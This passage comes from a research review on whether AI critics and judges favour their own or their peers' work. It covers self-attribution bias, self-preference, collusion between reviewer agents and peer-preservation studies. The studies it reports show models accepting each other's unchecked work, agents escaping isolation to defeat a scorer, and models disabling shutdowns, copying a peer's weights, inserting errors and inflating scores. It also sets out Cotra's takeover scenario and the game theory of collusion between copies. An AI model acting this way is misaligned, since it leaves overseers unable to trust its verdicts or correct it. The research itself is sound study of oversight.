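Some knowledge is much harder to bring out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A probe did better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe's average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

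For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Nothing in the experiment rewarded the model for withholding the name of a book's author, so it was unable to give the answer rather than motivated to hide it. A critic could likewise rate an answer with the right name above one with the wrong name, yet never write the right name in a critique.

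Results from arithmetic are more encouraging. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that probes could read the correct sum of two three-digit numbers from a model's activations even when the model wrote a wrong one. Having the model redo steps that a probe flagged as doubtful also improved its accuracy. The activations therefore contained the correction that a critique of the sum would need to supply.

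### Sensing an error and finding it

The judges in these experiments mostly assessed answers they had not written. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied models' own solutions to mathematics problems. On a small Qwen model, a probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan, Su and colleagues describe this as the model concealing what it knows.

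Their other results suggest that a model's activations may instead show that a problem is hard for it, which predicts errors without identifying any. When the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, probe scores differed moderately for three models and slightly for a fourth. They found no reliable difference for a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but they had only 14 problems to compare. Pointing out errors also helped little, and accuracy rose by only one percentage point even when the researchers limited revision requests to wrong answers.

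A useful critique has to say where the error is, and this seems to be harder to read from activations than whether there is one. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted two Qwen models from many points in their failed solutions. If restarts from before a step succeeded but restarts from after it almost never did, they counted that step as the point of failure. Their probe for wrong answers scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5, but a classifier using only features of the written text scored 0.77 to 0.78. No single probe located the failing step better than a rule based on the length of the solution, although an average of five probes did in one configuration. These results cover particular probes and two fairly small models, so they don't prove that the location is missing from the activations. They do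 make it risky to infer that a model could have written a useful critique because a probe detected a wrong answer.

Models seem to know more about their errors when researchers plant them. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, replaced a step in a chain of arithmetic with a wrong result, and their probes detected the change almost perfectly. The same probes could barely predict whether the model would give a wrong final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, the models gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases although their written reasoning still ended in a wrong result. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

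This silent recovery looks like knowledge that the model doesn't report, but it was much rarer for errors the models made themselves. Without planted errors, the smallest distilled model's reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of the problems, and its final answer recovered in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems). A model may notice a planted error easily because it would not have written it, so experiments with planted errors can overstate how much a model knows about its own errors.

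### What reinforcement learning might change

Saunders and colleagues trained their models to answer and critique by imitation. They said they didn't know whether larger models would still be better at critiquing themselves if both tasks were trained with reinforcement learning. The later experiments with probes don't settle this, because none of them compared a critic before and after its reward began to depend on the answer.

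Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap between the flaws a model knows about and those it reports if it rewards critiques separately from answers, as OpenAI did with confessions. It could widen the gap if a single reward covers both. A self-judging model may also leave out flaws because it can't describe them or wasn't trained to, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of withholding. A change in the gap is better evidence. For example, withholding is more likely if the gap widens once the critic's reward depends on the answer, while the critic remains just as good at describing the same kinds of flaws in answers that don't affect its reward.

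## Do models go easier on work they recognise as their own?

A model can judge an answer differently depending on who appears to have written it, even when no reward depends on the verdict. Researchers have studied two such effects. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same output more favourably when the conversation presents that output as its own.

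A model can prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, another answers 50% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the stronger model is right on 45% of the questions, and only the weaker model is right on 5%. When exactly one answer is right, a perfect judge would therefore choose the stronger model's answer 90% of the time. If the stronger model is itself the judge, it will appear to strongly prefer its own work.

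Differences in quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because the output being rated stays the same. For example, a model might give the function that exposes anna's tax return 3 out of 10 when a user pastes it in, but 7 when it appears as the model's own previous reply.

### One patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the models to rate code patches and other actions on a numerical scale, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

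One set of patches addressed issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

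In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. For a model's own patches, it fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The rater therefore misranked about one pair of patches in a hundred in a fresh context, compared with about eleven in a hundred in the same-turn format.

The separation got worse because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. This matters for training methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a right answer gets 9 and a wrong one gets 3. The average is 6, so training pushes the right answer up by 3 and the wrong one down by 3. Adding one point to both ratings would change nothing. But if the wrong answer's rating rises to 7 and the right one's stays at 9, the average becomes 8 and each push shrinks to 1. If the wrong answer's rating overtakes the right one's, training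 favours the wrong answer.

The effect also appeared in security reviews. Khullar and colleagues used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. They planted instructions to use unsafe practices, such as database queries open to attack, in code repository comments disguised as a maintainer's notes. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked a model whether the patches should be approved. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the format presented it as the model's own work.

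In a simulated office where an assistant could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the same disclosure was presented as its own action. The opposite pattern was five to ten times less common.

These cases resemble withholding, but the experiment offered no reward for leniency, and the effect does not require a motive. Khullar and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, but they suggest that training models to act as coherent agents can distort their later evaluations, much as people defend choices they have already made.

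### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues tested whether believing an action is their own makes models lenient. They presented insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only the stated author, telling the rater that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

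Position in the conversation was often not enough to inflate ratings either. When the patch came from another model, the previous-turn and same-turn formats usually had much less effect, and in the code-correctness setting the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both. Across writer-rater pairs, inflation occurred mostly when a model rated its own work. The largest effects therefore required both the model's own text and its placement in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way.

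However, ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake malware warnings, even though the rater had not produced any of the actions. On ethical essays and multiple-choice questions, the bias was weaker and varied between models.

A developer could easily miss this problem by testing a self-reviewing model only on a fixed set of other models' patches. The model would score an AUROC of 0.99 on that test but 0.89 when reviewing its own patches. DeepSeek's RewardBench result for V3 has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure how well V3 judges its own outputs.

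Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias. Where the bias did weaken with longer reasoning, they think this may be because the conversation looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

Several training methods use the formats in which ratings were least reliable. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques its reply in the same conversation, and the models that Africa and Ting trained wrote a grade directly after each answer. Moving the answer to a fresh context would remove the cue given by its position, but the critic would still share the author's knowledge. How much the bias affects training is unknown, because Khullar and colleagues studied ratings rather than written critiques and didn't train any models on those ratings.

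They also acknowledge that their prompts and datasets are simple, and that they did not test long tasks with many turns. They had few opportunities to study models that take extremely harmful actions without prompting. In some settings, a model may have inferred that the work wasn't its own, which would make the measured bias too small. Only the code-correctness test had ground truth. In the other tests, the main evidence of bias is a departure from the model's rating in a fresh context, and that rating could itself be wrong.

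### When is self-preference deserved?

Research on self-preference began with tasks that have no clear right answer. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries, and linked this ability to a preference for them. Training a model to recognise its own text better also increased its self-preference. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. As Khullar and colleagues describe that work, judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for them to predict, and a model's own text usually is. This would mean that a judge can favour its own work without recognising it.

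Neither explanation shows how much of the preference is a mistake. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check, namely mathematics, factual questions and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

Much of the self-preference was justified. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on factual questions. The 97% and 86% figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. On both kinds of question, better models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they chose their own answer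 more often than weaker models did.

The 86% still doesn't prove that the judge favours its own work. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation may repeat it when checking, and would then choose any answer that contains it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model. The bias towards its own work is then the difference between two probabilities:

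bias = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

The judge compares each answer with the same better one. If the judge is merely bad at the question, it should make the same mistake both times, so the difference should be zero.

Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. The average conceals large differences between judges:

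| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 voted for worse summaries more readily when other models had written them than when it had written them itself, so the repeat doesn't support the idea that it favoured itself. But the result rests on only 59 summaries and on GPT-5's opinion of which were worse. The positive results also come from small samples, with 58 questions for Llama-3.3-70B and 20 for Qwen2.5-72B, though both differences were statistically significant. Larger models still tended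 to show more bias after the control. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

The two groups disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues report that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and applied their control, but the results were inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased. Besides the control, the experiments differ in the models they used. Chen and colleagues included models trained for long reasoning, while Roytburg and colleagues prompted ordinary ones.

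When a model judges its own answers during training, the errors that this control removes matter as much as the bias that remains, because training would reward both. Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong solutions about 34% of its vote, which suggests that it would often accept a wrong solution regardless of who wrote it. Of the three failures, these errors look like a blind spot rather than a conflict of interest.

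When a policy ranks several of its own answers, as in the method of Yuan, Pang and colleagues, a general preference for its own work may have no effect, because it would raise every answer's score equally. A preference for familiar text would still affect the ranking, since some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others. A judge that scores unsurprising text higher would favour the policy's most typical answers, including its habitual mistakes.

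### Disguising the author

If recognition causes self-preference, hiding the author should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models chose an option and gave their reasoning, then judged their own answers against the other models' answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, when the correct figure was 66%. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, the judge preferred it more often if it recognised the answer as its own, with a correlation of 0.63.

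Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their answers less often and made better decisions when those answers were wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answers, and people rated the original and edited versions of 500 examples as equal in quality. This suggests that the edits did not work just by making the answers worse. Rewriting programs in another style, without changing what they did, had a similar effect on two Llama models.

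To remove the remaining differences in style, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. Recognition and harmful self-preference went up instead of down. The judge could still tell the answers apart by their content, and it picked the one it agreed with, an effect Mahbub and Feng call "shared belief".

Another test separated the effect of familiar wording from that of the judge's original choice by swapping the reasoning attached to each option. The three stronger judges chose the rival's correct option more often when it came with their own reasoning, so familiar wording sometimes outweighed their original choice. The two weaker judges did worse after the swap, seemingly because the rival's reasoning made them more likely to keep their own wrong option.

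Disguising who wrote an answer can therefore remove part of the bias, but not the part that comes from believing a wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng argue that no edit could remove that part completely, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of question, only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured itself, by 6.5 points. The synonym result is harder to explain by mistaken belief, since swapping in two synonyms doesn't change an answer's meaning. The edits may have hidden who wrote the answer, or they may only have made the text less familiar, which would fit Wataoka's account.

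### What developers measure

Anthropic uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models, so leniency between them would distort its safety assessments. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test for such leniency. Claude models graded transcripts of an AI agent, some of which showed the agent behaving unacceptably, for example by misleading the user or expanding its own permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, and Anthropic compared the grades.

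Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it was told that Claude had written the transcript, especially if it was also reminded that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured Claude in three of four variants of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

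Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the comparison on transcripts with unacceptable behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though of only 0.1 points out of ten.

The test measures self-attribution bias caused by an explicit label, although Anthropic calls the effect self-preference in the first card and self-recognition bias in the second. It varies the stated author but not the consequences of the verdict. In the April version, Anthropic used only transcripts from a smaller model that was not among the graders, so that a grader's ability to recognise its own work could not influence the result.

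That choice makes the effect of the label easy to interpret, but it excludes the conditions in which Khullar and colleagues found the largest bias. The near-zero scores on Anthropic's test are good evidence that a model isn't lenient towards work just because it is labelled as Claude's, but the model could still be lenient towards an answer it has just written.

The label test also cannot detect favour that arises because the grader and the graded model reason alike. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded how well other Claude models followed Anthropic's constitution, Anthropic cited its earlier self-preference results as a reason to expect little bias, but warned that a model that reasons like its grader may receive better scores for that reason alone. Changing the name on a transcript doesn't change the reasoning in it, so this kind of favour would raise the grades under both names equally, and the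 difference between them would stay at zero.

Newer models may also be harder to test with artificial transcripts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. A grader that suspects its fairness is being tested might grade more fairly than usual. A stronger test would compare a model's ratings of work it has just done with its ratings of the same work in a fresh context, on tasks where the correct rating is known.

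## Can copies of a model collude, and has it been observed?

Collusion requires both the author and the critic to take part, whereas a critic with self-attribution bias is lenient on its own text without any help from the author. Researchers have observed language models colluding when reviewing each other's work, in games whose feedback encouraged it. Claims about whether copies of a model would also collude on purpose, because they see a common interest, still rest mostly on argument rather than evidence.

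The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Copies of a model share its dispositions.
2. Each copy can predict what the other will do without a message.
3. Mutual approval serves something that both copies are trained towards or care about.
4. The overseer cannot tell an approval that hides a flaw from the approval of a clean answer.

If all four hold, a policy could knowingly leave in the flaw that lets ann open anna's files, expecting its copy to approve the function. The copy could approve it, expecting the same treatment when the roles are reversed.

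### Testing the premises

Shared weights make copies of a model likely to behave similarly, but different histories can outweigh this. Two copies that read the same text give the same probabilities to every possible continuation, but an author and a critic never read exactly the same text, and their memories grow more different over a long interaction. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) paired an agent that had got used to approving unchecked work with a fresh copy of the same model, GPT-6-Luna. In one episode, the experienced agent accepted its partner's summary as proof, while the fresh copy cited the rule against summaries and rejected.

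Prediction is where copies have a real advantage, since a copy can ask what it would do in the other's place. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on how the model reasons about its own choice. Suppose two copies review each other's flawed work, with invented payoffs. If both approve, each gets 3. If both report the flaw, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A copy that takes the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But suppose it believes that the other will choose as it does with probability q. Then:

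approving earns 3q

reporting earns q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Approving is now the better choice when q is above 2/3, and for an exact copy in the same situation q could be close to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what a copy will choose. In practice, a language model's choice depends on which way it reasons about this and whether it knows that it is facing a copy.

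Copies can also end up coordinated without any prediction, if training rewards both of them for mutual approval.

The third premise holds when the critic shares in the answer's reward. Otherwise, it holds only if the copies want a shared outcome beyond their own scores, such as keeping training from changing the model's values. Identical goals are not enough, because two copies that each want a high score for themselves have no more common interest than two runners who each want to win.

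Whether an overseer can detect collusion depends on the task. A test suite or a planted bug can expose a critic that approves faulty code. But when nobody can check a long proof or a strategic plan, the overseer sees the same approval whether the critic hid a flaw or there was none to report.

### Likely by default, or avoidable?

Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a well-known scenario in which copies of a model act together. In it, a company trains one model, called Alex, largely on human feedback, then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. Cotra argues that this training rewards Alex for looking good to its evaluators, including by deceiving them where they would not notice. Once the copies are powerful enough together, seizing control of their rewards would get them more reward than continuing to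 please people.

Cotra's essay treats the copies as one group, comparing them to an alien species under human control. She argues at length that their interests would conflict with those of humans, but largely assumes that they would not inform on each other. In a footnote, she mentions that developers could reward copies for exposing each other's lies. She calls this an important family of strategies but says it needs "significant caution".

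The assumption can hold even if copies don't strike a bargain. Models that come from similar data and similar training may have values closer to each other's than to any human's, and would then have reason to help each other for nothing in return. This applies most strongly to copies. But training can shape motives strongly, so closely related models that learn different roles might want different things. And when collusion does depend on a bargain, for example between a model and a successor that doesn't exist yet, each party has to trust a promise that the other could later break without penalty.

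Eric Drexler argues the opposite in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restating an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He holds that developers can easily avoid collusion, even among superintelligent systems, by choosing the conditions under which the systems work. The table compares his conditions with the case of a copy that critiques the policy.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A copy critiquing the policy |
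|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few have to cooperate | Many have to cooperate | Two |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | The only critic's silence is enough |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | Histories differ and goals conflict | Same weights, though rewards may differ |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information passes through limited channels | The critic reads the whole answer |
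| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone | Reviews may be separate, but updates carry habits forward |
| Common knowledge | All of them know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge | A capable model may work out the arrangement |

In most rows, self-critique falls on the side where collusion is easier. Drexler recommends systems with many diverse proposers and critics, often with opposed objectives, so his argument could be entirely right and still give little reason to think that copies won't collude.

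Sceptics argue that even diverse systems could collude. Two systems with different goals can both gain from deceiving an overseer unless one's gain is exactly the other's loss. A developer can write a zero-sum reward, but the goals a model learns may not match it. Sceptics also expect systems much smarter than their designers to find ways of cooperating that the designers hadn't thought of. Drexler, however, claims that some arrangements resist collusion. An example of one that fails doesn't refute this claim, but it is hard for developers to know which kind they have built.

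Limits on communication can fail. *PROVE* recounts that in July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a package repository as a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that they were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass unsolvable tasks. These agents weren't critics, but they did cooperate to defeat a check.

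### A rule that nobody can satisfy

The most detailed evidence on reviewers comes from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues describe and extend it in *PROVE*. Two agents running on the same model play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept the work only if it has received the other's complete work log. But a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule must reject.

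The feedback ignores the rule. It gives 10 points for a verdict that matches whether the work was in fact correct. If the other agent is right with probability p, then without the log:

accepting earns 10p

rejecting earns 10(1 − p)

Accepting therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues used got 87% of its tasks right, so an agent that followed the rule would be told it was wrong in about 87% of episodes.

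An obvious repair is to penalise the acceptance of faulty work. Suppose that accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and +1 if it is wrong. On average:

accepting earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

rejecting earns 1 − 2p

Accepting stops paying only when the penalty exceeds

λ = (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87 this is about 11, and at p = 0.99 it is 196. The more reliable the author, the larger the penalty needed to keep its reviewer from approving work without reading it, so a fixed penalty that works today would fail as the model improves.

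In Shi and colleagues' experiments, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of ten-episode runs across ten models. Using a more capable model did not prevent this. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, both Claude Opus 4.6 agents accepted each other's work without the log in 82% of episodes, even though that model solved the most tasks. The rates for the other models ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

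The agents usually persuaded themselves to accept without the raw log. After each episode they wrote a private note about the result, and 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. One agent wrote that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". When an agent that had been rejecting wrote a note relaxing the rule, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

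This was a game between models with fixed weights. The agents learned from text in their memory, and neither was a critic in a training run. But the same incentive would exist in any training that scores a reviewer only on whether its verdict matched the outcome, because the reviewer can do well by guessing that a good author is right.

Luo and colleagues later trained a model to remove the behaviour, rewarding verdicts according to the evidence behind them. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, a right verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The probability p no longer affects which verdict earns the higher reward, so the reward needs no adjustment as the author improves.

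They also rewarded each agent for solving its own task, because the same weights did both jobs. After four updates, task success was 86.7% with this extra reward and 80.8% without it.

Training used 192 six-episode interactions. On new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

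The method depends on a program that can confirm that the log arrived, which here meant matching strings of characters. Luo and colleagues say the method doesn't work for rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. Checking whether a critic has really followed each step of a proof takes that kind of judgment.

### What the colluding agents had learned

Cahyono used a version of the same game to find out what keeps collusion going. He saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, when both agents in a pair had accepted without the log for the second time. He then resumed each history under changed conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

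| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

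The unexplained penalty cancelled everything an agent could earn by accepting, so rejecting was at least as profitable no matter how reliable the partner was. Most agents kept accepting. The reward had started the behaviour, but after that the agents followed the precedent in their memories more than the current payoffs. They had only four episodes to notice the penalty, and might have adjusted with more time.

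Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. With the reward stopped, the fresh copy never accepted without the log, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. It kept giving approvals without getting any back, which is hard to reconcile with a bargain.

The agents also did not have to be copies to collude. When the reward continued and the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When the colluder was GPT-6-Luna or Gemini, a DeepSeek newcomer led to more collusion than a newcomer running the colluder's own model. Two agents given the same feedback can learn to collude separately, and in this game the newcomer's learning speed mattered more than whether it shared its partner's weights.

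In the most revealing test, Cahyono removed the original obstacle by telling the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made one agent's work faulty. Colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and colluding Gemini agents in 2 of 45. The agents had learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence, and once they could read the log, they reported the faults.

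### Judges that know what a low score will do

If models wanted to protect each other, a judge should become more lenient when a bad verdict would harm the model it is judging. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair et al., 2026) tested this with three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled a fixed set of answers as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the prompt mentioned no consequences. The other prompts each stated one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

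The judges became more lenient, mainly towards ambiguous answers that presented harmful information as general knowledge. On two sets of safety questions, the share of such answers that a judge labelled unsafe fell by up to 7.1 percentage points under the threat of retraining and up to 6.5 under the threat of shutdown. The largest fall, 9.8 points (from 33.1% to 23.3%), came with the promise of deployment.

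Typical effects were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across all types of answer, depending on the judge and condition. The detailed results in their appendix give smaller averages for the two safety sets, between 0.3 and 2.6 points.

A protective motive explains this pattern poorly. If the judges were protecting the model, they should have been most lenient when the threat was permanent, but shutdown had slightly less effect than retraining on average. The promise of deployment also produced leniency, though it posed no threat. The ambiguous safety answers came from a Llama model unrelated to any of the judges, which weakens the argument that a judge with a liking for other models would also want to see them deployed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes makes these models avoid conflict, which explains all three conditions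 without assuming that the judge cares what happens to the model.

They also searched the distilled model's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the stakes, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But they searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". These should turn up at least occasionally when a model reasons about harmful requests, whatever it has been told, so a count of zero may mean that the search wasn't working.

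### Models that protect a peer

Experiments on "peer preservation" come closer to deliberate protection. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues report that models act to keep another model running even when nobody has given them that goal. They tested models including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety*, each model had an administrative role in which it evaluated other AI systems' performance, and in some scenarios it had to recommend or carry out a shutdown. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) recounts one scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

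Every model in the study showed some form of the behaviour. They deliberately introduced errors into their responses, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied a peer's weights to another location. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds Leading AI Models Defy Orders to Protect Peer Systems*, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown in 99.7% of tests with a friendly peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in 97% of such tests.

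The behaviour most relevant to a critic is giving a peer a higher score than it deserves. A follow-up paper, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, lists this among the ways models protect others from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. A model that would inflate a score to save a peer could also leave a flaw out of a critique when it believes a bad review would get the peer replaced.

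There are reasons to be careful about that step. An artificial scenario that puts a friendly AI in danger may read like a story in which the sympathetic character is supposed to rescue it, and the models were trained on many such stories. A model may also resist deleting anything valuable that cannot be restored. To separate this from concern for a peer, researchers could compare how the model behaves when the server holds another model and when it holds something like an irreplaceable archive. Less is also at stake in a routine training critique, which changes one reward among millions, and no peer faces deletion if the critic mentions ann's access to anna's files.

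### Telling intended collusion from a shared habit

A model that colludes deliberately approves an answer because of what it expects the approval to achieve, so its behaviour should change with its expectations. It would stop if it learned that its partner no longer returned the favour, or that approval no longer served their common aim. It would also approve work it could see was faulty, as long as it expected the overseer to miss the fault. A reviewer that merely has a bad habit of approving would do so regardless of the partner, and might well report a fault it was shown.

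By these tests, the agents in Cahyono's experiments were acting out of habit, since they kept approving for partners that gave nothing back and rejected faulty work once they could read the log. Even an open agreement is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. Some of the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs had agreed in their messages to relax the rule, while in others one agent had relaxed it privately. When the reward stopped without notice, both groups still accepted in 100% of episodes. The models in the peer-preservation study look more purposeful, because they took active steps against their instructions and sometimes concealed them, but they were protecting a peer from shutdown rather than exchanging approvals.

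The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Agents that accept summaries because the full log won't fit need a wider channel or a reward that depends on the evidence. Both remedies worked in the game. A model that colluded on purpose could respond to the same training by learning when the developer checks the evidence. It would then reject unsupported work in those cases and approve its copy's flawed work where no program could detect the flaws.

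## When do the critic and the answer share the same blind spot?

A critic can also approve a flawed answer when it has no reason to be lenient. Suppose it gains nothing from the answer's reward and cannot tell who wrote it. It reviews a function that should keep the user ann out of other users' folders, tests her account on bob's folder, sees that access is refused, and approves the function. The policy that wrote the function had run the same kind of test. Neither tested the folder of a user called anna, which ann can open because the function only checks whether the folder's name starts with "ann".

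### Where shared blind spots come from

Two copies of a model learned from the same pretraining text, so both are prone to miss mistakes that are common in that text. Fine-tuning can add further blind spots. If the people who rated code seldom checked file permissions, the policy learned that code with unsafe permissions gets approved, and the critic learned to approve it. The two may also reason in similar ways, so that checking an answer amounts to solving the problem again by the same method.

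*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observed this repetition in six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged answers in a fresh context that did not identify which model wrote them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher if it had written the answer, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would then accept 70% to 90% of its own. Models recognising their own style could explain part of the difference. But when they answered the questions again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the original error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

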